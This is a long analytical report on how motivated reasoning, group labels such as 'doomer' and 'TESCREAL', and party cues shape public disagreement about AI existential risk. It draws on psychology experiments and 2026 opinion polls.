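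Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the difficulty to the usual design of experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see evidence that favours one party or the other. Evidence that favours a person's party also tends to fit what that person already believed, so the researchers cannot tell whether party loyalty or prior belief affected the answers.

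Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far honest readers can diverge. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the danger is not real)

Suppose two readers both think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, which gives odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. An expert then warns that the danger is real. One reader thinks the expert is four times as likely to give this warning if the worry is justified as if it is not. The other thinks experts of this kind would give the warning almost regardless, so this reader puts the ratio at only 1.1.

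For the trusting reader, the odds become 0.11 × 4, or about 0.44, which is a probability of 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or 31 percent. For the sceptical reader, the odds become 0.11 × 1.1, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11 percent. The two readers started with the same estimate and read the same words, but they ended 20 percentage points apart even though neither was trying to please a group.

A warning can even reduce an honest reader's belief. Someone may think that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, and would keep quiet about a danger that might bring in regulators. This third reader considers a company's warning half as likely if the danger is real:

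| How the reader sees the source | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 80% | 20% | 4 | 10% | 31% |
| Warns about everything | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 10% | 11% |
| Uses fear as advertising | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |

People who trust a source equally can also move further apart after reading it if they start with different beliefs. If one reader puts the risk at 5 percent and another at 40 percent, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises their estimates to about 17 and 73 percent. Both estimates have risen, but the gap between them has grown from 35 to 55 percentage points. Polarization after reading the same evidence is therefore not enough to show bias.

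### Prior beliefs against party

Some experiments have tried to measure the two influences separately. In October 2020, Maguire and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all of which divided the parties at the time. Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well, whichever side the data supported. The researchers concluded that people relied on their prior beliefs about each topic.

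The clearest example was a question on which political parties had no position. A table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with seasonal flu had a dry cough. The table had two versions with opposite results, but across both, 86 percent of participants said dry cough was more common with COVID-19. They apparently relied on what they had heard about the disease and overlooked the numbers.

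Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, came to a similar conclusion about guns. Of the 1,000 Americans in their experiment, 496 said what effect they expected gun control to have on crime before they saw the data. The rest answered the same questions about a skin cream and rashes. Numeracy amplified people's bias towards what they had expected, but not their bias towards their political side. Highly numerate people may therefore still check unwelcome numbers more carefully than welcome ones, even if party loyalty isn't the reason. The participants came from an online work platform and most were Democrats, so this result deserves less weight than one from a representative sample.

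Kahan replies, in a passage Maguire and colleagues quote, that a person's identity may shape both their prior beliefs and how much weight they give to new evidence. The two would then be correlated without one causing the other. In the worked example, the sceptical reader's figure of 1.1 might reflect a wish to agree with friends who make fun of AI researchers.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every prior belief and every judgment about a source can count as a product of identity, measuring them cannot provide evidence against the theory. Testing it would then require an experiment that changes people's identity without changing what they know.

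Stagnaro and colleagues offer some support for both sides. Controlling for participants' prior beliefs only slightly reduced the advantage from an answer that suited a person's politics, from 9.3 points to 8.1. An answer that fitted the person's prior belief added a further 6 points. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining 8.1 points could come from prior beliefs the questions missed.

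### Assigning a group at random

*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026, *Psychological Science*) reports two experiments of the kind needed to test Kahan's theory, with 1,411 American adults in total. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they know as well as in their loyalties, so the researchers created new groups.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which participants took a fake personality test that supposedly revealed whether they belonged to Team Spain or Team Greece. The researchers actually assigned the teams at random and put some people in no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and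 others flattered Greece. Because the teams were assigned at random, neither should have known more than the other about either country.

The researchers measured how well people tell true statements from false ones separately from their threshold, which is how convincing a statement has to seem before they accept it. A simple score would mix the two. Suppose members of Team Spain accept 70 percent of the true statements that flatter Spain and 40 percent of the false ones, but 60 percent of the true statements that flatter Greece and 30 percent of the false ones. They tell true from false equally well in both cases, but they have a lower threshold for statements that flatter Spain.

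The real participants showed this kind of bias, setting a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team. The teams did not differ in prior knowledge, so the result is good evidence that identity alone can affect what people accept as true.

It is weaker evidence for Kahan's explanation of why this happens. Members of Team Spain had been on the team for only a few minutes and had no friends or jobs to lose by doubting a claim about Nobel Prizes. Their bias may have come from liking their own side, or from playing along with what they thought the researchers wanted. Neither depends on the social penalty for dissent that is central to Kahan's theory.

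The experiment also does not show how much of the disagreement between real parties comes from identity. A lifelong Republican is much more attached to the party than a member of Team Greece is to the team, which could increase the bias. But real party members have also spent years reading different news and trusting different people. The experiment removed those differences, and outside it they could contribute more to disagreement than identity does.

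### Implications for arguments about AI

These experiments concerned nanotechnology, skin cream, guns, immigration, COVID-19 and two European countries. What they imply for AI is therefore an inference, and the two explanations lead to different advice:

| | If people are protecting an identity | If people have different beliefs and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who resists a warning | Members of groups that have taken a side | Anyone who began sceptical or distrusts the source |
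| What more evidence does | Little, while the belief still marks membership | Moves people if they find it hard to explain away |
| What an advocate should do first | Keep the belief from becoming a badge | Find out what the audience believes and whom it trusts |

Kahan and colleagues conclude that better science education will not end a dispute once positions have become symbols of loyalty. They propose separating the facts from the group meanings attached to them. Most voters' friendships do not yet depend on their views about superintelligence, so preventing such meanings from forming around AI would be easier than removing them later.

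If different levels of trust are the main obstacle, repeating a warning is a slow way to persuade. The sceptical reader in the worked example would need about 15 independent warnings, each 1.1 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, to reach the 31 percent that the trusting reader reached after one. A statement with hundreds of signatures may count as little more than one warning to a reader who thinks the signers copied each other or share the same interests.

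Trust probably matters more for judging AI existential risk than for reading any of the tables in these experiments. A reader who doubts a claim about gun bans could in principle check the numbers. No data compare outcomes with and without superintelligence, so the case for the risk depends on theory, forecasts and expert judgment. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests disagreed about forecasts and causes. This is consistent with honest disagreement, though people can also choose forecasts that match their friends' views.

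Where figures exist, advocates can present them in ways that reduce errors on both sides. Yu and Opfer found that people were 75 percent more accurate when the data appeared on number lines, which show each proportion as a length, than in a table. The improvement did not depend on whether the data supported or contradicted a person's politics. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, also found that simplifying the problem reduced the bias in people's conclusions. A report on AI safety tests would therefore do better to show the share of tests each system failed than to give raw counts and leave readers to do the division.

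Researchers could test these explanations on AI with a similar table, using results from an invented study of whether compulsory safety testing reduced serious failures. They would first ask participants what they expected and which experts they trusted. If people misread unwelcome results only when the results conflicted with their expectations, prior beliefs would be the better explanation. If group membership still mattered among people with the same expectations and trust, the case for identity would be stronger. Adding randomly assigned teams, as Hubeny and colleagues did, would strengthen that case further.

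Identity protection may already be strong in the small communities where people argue about AI every day. Someone whose friends and colleagues all work on AI safety could lose standing with them by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. An engineer at an AI company faces a similar risk in deciding that the work is reckless. The engineer's opinion also affects the danger more than an ordinary voter's does, so getting it right matters more. Kahan's theory gives both of them a reason to check the arguments they like as carefully as the ones they don't.

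## Group labels in the AI risk debate

People who argue about AI risk already use group labels such as "doomer" and "Luddite." These labels are a form of identity framing, because a listener who finds a labeled person's claim plausible also has to consider whether they want to be that kind of person.

| Label | Usual target | Implied fault | Claim that still needs an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | People who fear that AI will cause human extinction | Gloom or hysteria | Developers could lose control of advanced AI |
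| TESCREAL | Movements that hope for or fear a radically different future | Elitism with roots in eugenics | AI that outperforms people would transform the world |
| Tech bro | Men who build, fund or promote technology | Arrogance and ignorance of ordinary life | AI will bring cures and wealth |
| Luddite | People who want to slow or restrict technology | Hatred of progress | AI will destroy jobs faster than it creates them |

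According to *What is an "AI doomer"?*, people use "doomer" both for those who think extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth preventing and for those who think it is highly probable. The first group includes heads of AI companies. Someone who hears a speaker called a doomer therefore can't tell whether the speaker puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent or 95 percent.

*Some reasons to not say doomer* recommends avoiding the word even when no insult is intended, because others use it as an insult, and suggests "AI pessimist" instead. It also acknowledges that the people it describes could reclaim the label. A neutral name is hard to find. "AI safety" is too broad, since most papers on it are not about catastrophic risk.

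### Nerds and humanists

Many of the labels contrast two stereotypes, nerds who calculate the odds of distant futures and humanists who care about people and power today. But some of the best-known critics of the nerds have technical training themselves.

People worried that AI risk was becoming a tribal belief before most of the labels existed. In 2012, a LessWrong user noticed that some of the forum's least civil recent discussions were about whether AI risk was serious and what to do about it. Another user thought this might be good news, since people could not take the risk seriously without making it political. Someone objected that the stakes were too high for the careless reasoning that politics encourages.

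In *Know Thy Futurist* (Boston Review, October 2017), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists by whether they were worried and whether they believed in a singularity, a moment when technology advances so fast that it changes the nature of existence.

| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in a singularity | Very rich hobbyists, mostly young or middle-aged white men, who hope to live forever | Mostly men, including LessWrong users and effective altruists, who estimate the odds of disaster |
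| Does not believe in one | Paid speakers who sell optimism to companies | O'Neil's own group, mostly women, gay men and people of colour, with little money or influence |

O'Neil argued that there was no need to imagine future suffering, because algorithms were already rejecting qualified job applicants and leading judges to give longer sentences. She described the worried believers as sympathetic but "woefully simplistic" about current human problems.

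The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that O'Neil never gave a real argument about what the future would be like. He mockingly summarized O'Neil's argument as saying that three groups were wrong because many of their members were white men who had never been oppressed, so the fourth group had to be right.

The complaint is fair about the singularity, since O'Neil gave almost no evidence about whether one would happen. But the essay did argue about priorities, based on harms that people could already document. Its weak point is the claim that an average person would see no difference between a singularity and being sorted into the losing side by today's software. That holds only if the worried believers are wrong, because the singularity they fear could kill people who would survive losing a job to an unfair algorithm.

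Ben Hoffman, another blogger, defended O'Neil's approach in *Defense against discourse*. He thought most people had learned from experience that abstract arguments are usually attempts to build a coalition, so it is safer for them to ask whether the speaker is a friend than to take the argument at face value. Hoffman found this sad but reasonable. As a remedy, he proposed that futurists show they could be trusted, in ways that would be hard to fake.

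In the comments, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted, for the sake of argument, that people might judge speakers instead of arguments, but he objected that O'Neil had judged them unfairly by choosing the most absurd things each group had ever discussed. Another commenter thought Alexander had misread the essay and that it was about what to think of futurists, not the future.

### Rival ways of drawing the line

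The labels multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, they argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They wrote that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to escape accountability.

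A summary by Globaia adds that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection. These caveats matter because the acronym is easy to apply to individuals, while the paper is about the ideas behind the AI race. The history of an idea also does not settle whether a powerful AI system could escape control.

Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should not attempt AGI and should instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Many safety advocates who want a halt to superintelligence would agree with much of this. Someone who knows only the label would expect the two camps to want opposite things.

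In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among the names of what he called a six-decade demoralization campaign against technology. He traced many of the campaign's ideas to communism, named collectivism and central planning as enemies, and wrote that economic growth had continued despite "howling from Communists and Luddites". A libertarian who accepts this framing has a reason to reject a warning about AI before hearing it.

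Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But he also attacked experts as delusional and unaccountable, and described people who hold the ideas as suffering from resentment and bitterness. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that the passage on lives AI could save would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped there.

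*AI doomers will doom us* uses similar imagery, comparing a proposed body to monitor AI training to a "politburo". The post also argues that an unelected body with the power to ban technologies could threaten a free society, and that advocates of control had not discussed this danger. That argument does not depend on the label, and safety advocates can answer it by explaining which courts or legislatures would oversee the regulator.

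The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put doomers and enthusiasts, whom they call boosters, on the same side. In *The AI Con* (2025), they criticise p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They think it lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring real victims. One such victim is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a thief.

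In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that both groups treat AI as imminent and inevitable, and that calling a system deadly is a way of calling it powerful. Hanna added that the two groups include many of the same people. This is partly true, since heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But people who agree that AI will be powerful may still want opposite laws, and lawmakers have to choose between them.

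These groupings contradict each other. Andreessen puts critics of present harms in the same camp as people who fear extinction, while Bender and Hanna put people who fear extinction in the same camp as Andreessen. Each grouping makes sense for one question, such as whether to slow AI down or whether to believe predictions about its power, but misleads on others.

### When it matters who is speaking

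Listeners often have good reason to consider who is speaking, since a clever advocate can make a false claim sound convincing. One commenter on Hoffman's post argued that someone who cannot judge the arguments can only judge the people making them, and gave the example of ignoring a school of economics because a trusted economist rejects it.

Companies' financial interests give listeners another reason to doubt claims about AI's power. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. A company that profits when investors expect its products to be enormously powerful has an incentive to exaggerate that power.

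People's actions can also cast doubt on their arguments. Hoffman pointed out that OpenAI, then the most prominent organisation founded over AI risk, had announced a mission that was exactly wrong according to nearly all credible arguments about the risk. Anyone who predicted its actions from those arguments would have been mistaken.

Speakers have blind spots too, including what O'Neil described as an "I win" blind spot, in which people assume a system must be good because it has worked for them. Someone who has never been denied a loan by an algorithm may overlook that harm in good faith. A debate among similar people can therefore leave out whole subjects, even if they all reason well about the ones they raise.

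These are reasons to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a company's warning is no evidence either way if the company would be equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real.

A fact about a speaker is useful for judging a claim if it makes the speaker more likely to make that claim even if the claim is false. Owning shares in an AI company can have this effect on claims about the company's products. Being a white man, or having read science fiction as a teenager, is a much weaker sign that someone's forecast is wrong, though it may help explain what the person overlooked.

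Interests are also easy to find on every side. An AI executive may exaggerate risks to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. A critic of the industry may have a book to sell, and a safety researcher may depend on donors who fear extinction. If an interest were enough to dismiss an argument, almost every argument about AI could be dismissed.

Group labels replace argument when listeners judge the speaker and don't consider the claim. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a Washington Post article that quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison describes how a community behaves, and its members could be as devoted as a religious group and still be right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

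### What the two sides disagree about

If the labels were a good guide, doomers and their opponents would differ mainly in temperament or values. Koçak and colleagues tested something close to this by analyzing the arguments of podcast guests. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one, and sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.

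The researchers then had language models compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, including arguments by people who had never met. The models searched each pair for conflicting premises. They separated underlying disagreements from those that would disappear once the underlying ones were resolved.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction is unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a catastrophic failure. The labels "optimist" and "doomer" describe their conclusions accurately but leave out their disagreement about how fast AI will progress and whether people could recover from mistakes.

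Some types of premise are more common than others, so the researchers compared how often each type caused a disagreement with how often speakers used it:

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of disagreements | Companionship: share of premises | Companionship: share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
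| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 33.4% |

The last figure is a share of all disagreements, while the others count only underlying disagreements. On existential risk, about two thirds of the disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and fewer were about values than the share of premises about values would predict.

Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits, but questioned whether a relationship with a machine offers the kind of good that people want from each other. More evidence about loneliness would do little to settle their disagreement.

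The contrast between the topics is less certain than it looks. Causes were still the largest source of disagreement about companions, and the extra disagreement over values and definitions was not statistically significant. The researchers had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. Only 26 percent of the companionship pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82 percent of the existential risk pairs, so many people on opposite "sides" about companions could both be right.

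All the conclusions come from one podcast, whose guests are mostly experts or people close to the field. They talk for two or three hours with a host interested in how they reason, which probably leads to more argument and less name-calling than on social media. The reasons they give may also differ from what first convinced them. Members of the public could disagree for other reasons, including group loyalty.

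Language models did most of the analysis and had to infer many of the premises. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. But they checked the arguments against 30 summaries that language models had written, and these summaries had already been used in an earlier round of checks. This check did not cover the later step of classifying disagreements.

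The study also compared optimists with pessimists. It did not compare people who fear extinction with those who think the subject distracts from present harms, so we can learn little from it about the dispute between Alexander and O'Neil. That dispute is partly about what deserves attention, and values could play a larger part in it than in the one studied.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

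Hostility between these camps makes most sense if they are competing for the same limited attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this distraction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to produce effects such as hype and investment, and those effects would have to draw attention away from present harms. It questions both steps. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and companies have continued to show concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

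*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the competition takes place in people's minds. Its three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in style.

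The headlines about extinction worked as intended. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with those of the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Effect in Study 1 or 2 | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
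| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are positive, but only the first is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The negative estimate, a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies.

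The third study was larger and did not replicate the drop. Its published p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.29 points, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.42. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a scale with a range of nine points. Reading about extinction may slightly reduce how serious present harms seem, but is unlikely to stop people worrying about them.

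Present harms also remained the greater concern throughout. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. Some may have found extinction too implausible to imagine, or may have used the top of the scale for both.

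Each participant read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. They also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about the other. Governments and funders have to choose, because an hour of a legislature's time or a research grant can go to only one subject.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that discussing existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it distracts institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing this would require tracking budgets, hearings and news coverage over time. Until someone does, critics of the attention given to existential risk can reasonably say that it competes for funding, but they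 have little basis for saying that it makes the public indifferent to bias or job losses.

### Bringing an enemy to mind

If the public can worry about both dangers, presenting them as rival causes may itself do harm. No published experiment appears to have added "doomer" or "tech bro" to an otherwise identical argument about AI. The closest evidence comes from a study of political beliefs. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) tested whether people disagree more just after thinking about a conflict between groups.

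The 12,960 American participants gave their views on ten issues, such as the causes of poverty, immigrants' crime rates and abortion. Before answering, some of them chose from a list the group that they and people like them found most threatening. One list named economic enemies, such as billionaires who evade taxes, big business, trade union activists and communists. The other named cultural enemies, including evangelicals and the Black Lives Matter movement. Participants then described their enemy and the people who shared that enemy, and predicted how much the two groups would disagree on each issue.

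The control group first answered questions about threatening animals, so that they too had thought about threats, but not about social conflict. They chose enemies only after giving their views. No group received new information about the issues.

Thinking about an enemy before answering increased disagreement between the opposing groups by 8 to 35 percent, depending on the issue. A 2-point gap between the groups' average answers on the study's 0-to-10 scale, for example, would grow to between 2.16 and 2.7 points. Answers changed on questions of fact as well as policy. The effect held among independents and after accounting for party, so it did not come only from reminding people which party they supported.

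Gennaioli and colleagues explain this through stereotypes. When people are thinking about a conflict, they see themselves more as members of one side, and their beliefs move towards what they think is typical of that side. This differs from identity-protective cognition because participants had no new evidence to misjudge. Participants who expected very little disagreement between their group and its enemy became less polarized than similar people in the control group.

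A label in a post about AI would probably have a weaker effect than the one in the experiment. Participants named their own enemy, wrote about it and considered its views before each answer, while someone scrolling past the word "doomer" may hardly notice it. The effect was also larger on issues where the groups already disagreed more. Most social groups have no settled views on superintelligence, so there may not yet be much disagreement for a label to increase.

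That could change if advocates connect AI to older conflicts. The experiment's list of enemies included "billionaires" and "communists," and both already appear in arguments about AI. An advocate who presents AI risk as a fight against oligarchs, or AI regulation as a communist project, ties AI to a conflict in which people have already taken sides.

### Calling the source biased

People can also use labels to attack the source of an argument directly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such an attack on ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. The 2,144 Americans in their experiment each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed that view for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had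 instructed to change the person's mind truthfully.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. A stronger version also described the possible political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party. Another group read only that chatbots can be biased and that companies try to correct this. The control group saw a blank screen.

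| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (scale from 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the stronger message is 16 to 40 percent. That message also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their original view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Both messages about party bias reduced persuasion more than the general remark about bias did, so naming an opponent reduced persuasion beyond the effect of admitting that chatbots make mistakes.

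Participants who read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more than the control group. The message may have made them defend their side, but they may also have been responding sensibly to being told that a source was unreliable. The message made a factual claim about training data, which is a better reason for caution than a bare insult.

The chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect even with the stronger message. If human advocates were affected in the same way, calling a safety researcher a tool of the other party would weaken the researcher's argument but leave it mostly persuasive. That is a large assumption, because people may react differently to a scientist than to a chatbot. The conversations also concerned economic questions on which experts largely agree, whereas experts disagree about AI existential risk. Without a consensus to rely on, listeners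 might give more weight to what they have heard about the speaker.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a registered trial, applies similar ideas to AI. Wang planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. They would then state their views on AI policies and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of technology. Wang set the end date at 1 November 2026, and the registry entry contains no results.

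With 600 participants, Wang's trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in how opposing groups respond only if that difference is about 0.56 standard deviations or larger, so a null result would not rule out smaller effects. Because participants report their expectations about AI before they reflect on their identity, the trial can show whether thinking about a group changes which policies and causes people support, but not whether it changes how dangerous they think AI is.

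## Party cues and partisan division over AI risk

Few Americans belong to a camp in the AI debate, but most prefer one of the two main political parties. If the parties take opposite sides on AI, a warning about its risks could sound Democratic or Republican even to people who have never heard the word "doomer". Polls from autumn 2026 show support for safety rules in both parties, although Democrats have become more suspicious of AI companies than Republicans are.

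### How a new issue becomes partisan

A party cue is a signal of where a political party or its leaders stand, and people use it as a shortcut for forming an opinion. A new issue becomes partisan when leaders take opposite sides and supporters who know little about it follow them. If the split lasts, people come to expect Democrats and Republicans to hold different views on the issue. Kahan's theory predicts that people who then change their minds will lose standing with their own group.

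Suppose 60 percent of each party's supporters favour compulsory safety tests for AI. Democratic leaders then come out for the tests and Republican leaders against them. Half of each party's supporters hear about this, and a third of those who hear it and disagree with their leaders change their minds:

- Republican support falls to 60 − (60 × ½ × ⅓) = 50 percent.
- Democratic support rises to 60 + (40 × ½ × ⅓) ≈ 67 percent.

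A gap of 17 points has opened, but if the parties are equal in size, average support has fallen by less than two points.

Someone who shares a party's values and has no time to study AI may reasonably follow the party's cues, though leaders sometimes choose a position to please donors or oppose a rival. Some voters also choose leaders who already agree with them, so a poll in which Republicans agree with Republican leaders does not show which group influenced the other.

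### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American state legislators dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022, when the parties had few settled positions on it. They identify four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which area of policy the issue falls under. An area such as criminal justice has lobby groups and long-running arguments, which carry over to AI when legislators treat it as part of that area.

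In December 2021, the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Offices in 44 states replied, 129 in all, or about 2 percent.

| Trigger | Little difference between the parties | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern (76% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans) | Racial bias, in debates over state bills |
| Policy tools | Making companies assess the risks of some products | Formal government regulation (favoured by 67% of Democrats, 38% of Republicans) |
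| Participants | Academics, when the question is about ethics | Private companies, which Republicans ranked as more important to listen to |
| Policy area | Driverless cars (28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans saw more risk than benefit) | Police use of AI (51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans saw more risk than benefit) |

With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is as much as 18 points. The 33-point gap over police use is too large to be due to chance. The six-point gap over ethical risks could reflect a true gap of 20 points, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement between the parties than of agreement.

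All four triggers mattered in Idaho in 2019, when legislators debated a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One representative denied this, and a speaker for the state's defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" that would delay reform of an unfair bail system.

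The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasised instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which moved the discussion from crime to the state's use of technology. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

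Another reason, besides careful wording, was that companies that insure bail lose business when courts release people without it. The head of their trade association helped draft the bill. In Colorado two years later, a bill on AI in insurance pricing focused on racial discrimination and set insurers against civil rights groups. It passed on a party-line vote.

By these standards, AI existential risk starts with an advantage, because loss of control is a new problem that neither party is identified with. The remedies are more likely to divide the parties, since a new federal regulator or a ban revives the argument about the size of government. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept the rules to prevent stronger ones and Democrats accept them as a first step towards stronger ones.

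The researchers studied only bills that became law, none of which concerned existential risk. Their framework explains the four cases well, but those cases don't show how often the same triggers cause a bill to fail.

### Opinion by party in 2026

Americans seem more divided by party on some questions about AI than on others. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a 22-point gap between the parties over the pace of AI, but similar shares of each party consider it highly important to keep AI under human control.

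Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports trust figures from a February survey. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September. It lists no sponsor, so it deserves less weight.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% |
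| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 65% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 74% | 61% |
| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |

The parties differ most over Trump and least over whether safety should come first. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, on AI policy, Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about harm to the environment.

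In a national Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33 percent).

In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. A majority that large must include many Republicans. If Republicans make up 30 percent of adults, 16 of every 30 Republicans, or 53 percent, would be in favour even if all the 14 percent who did not express support were Republicans.

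Most voters also supported stricter AI rules when the alternative was keeping the lead over China, a common argument against regulation. The polling firm Change Research put this choice to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, as reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

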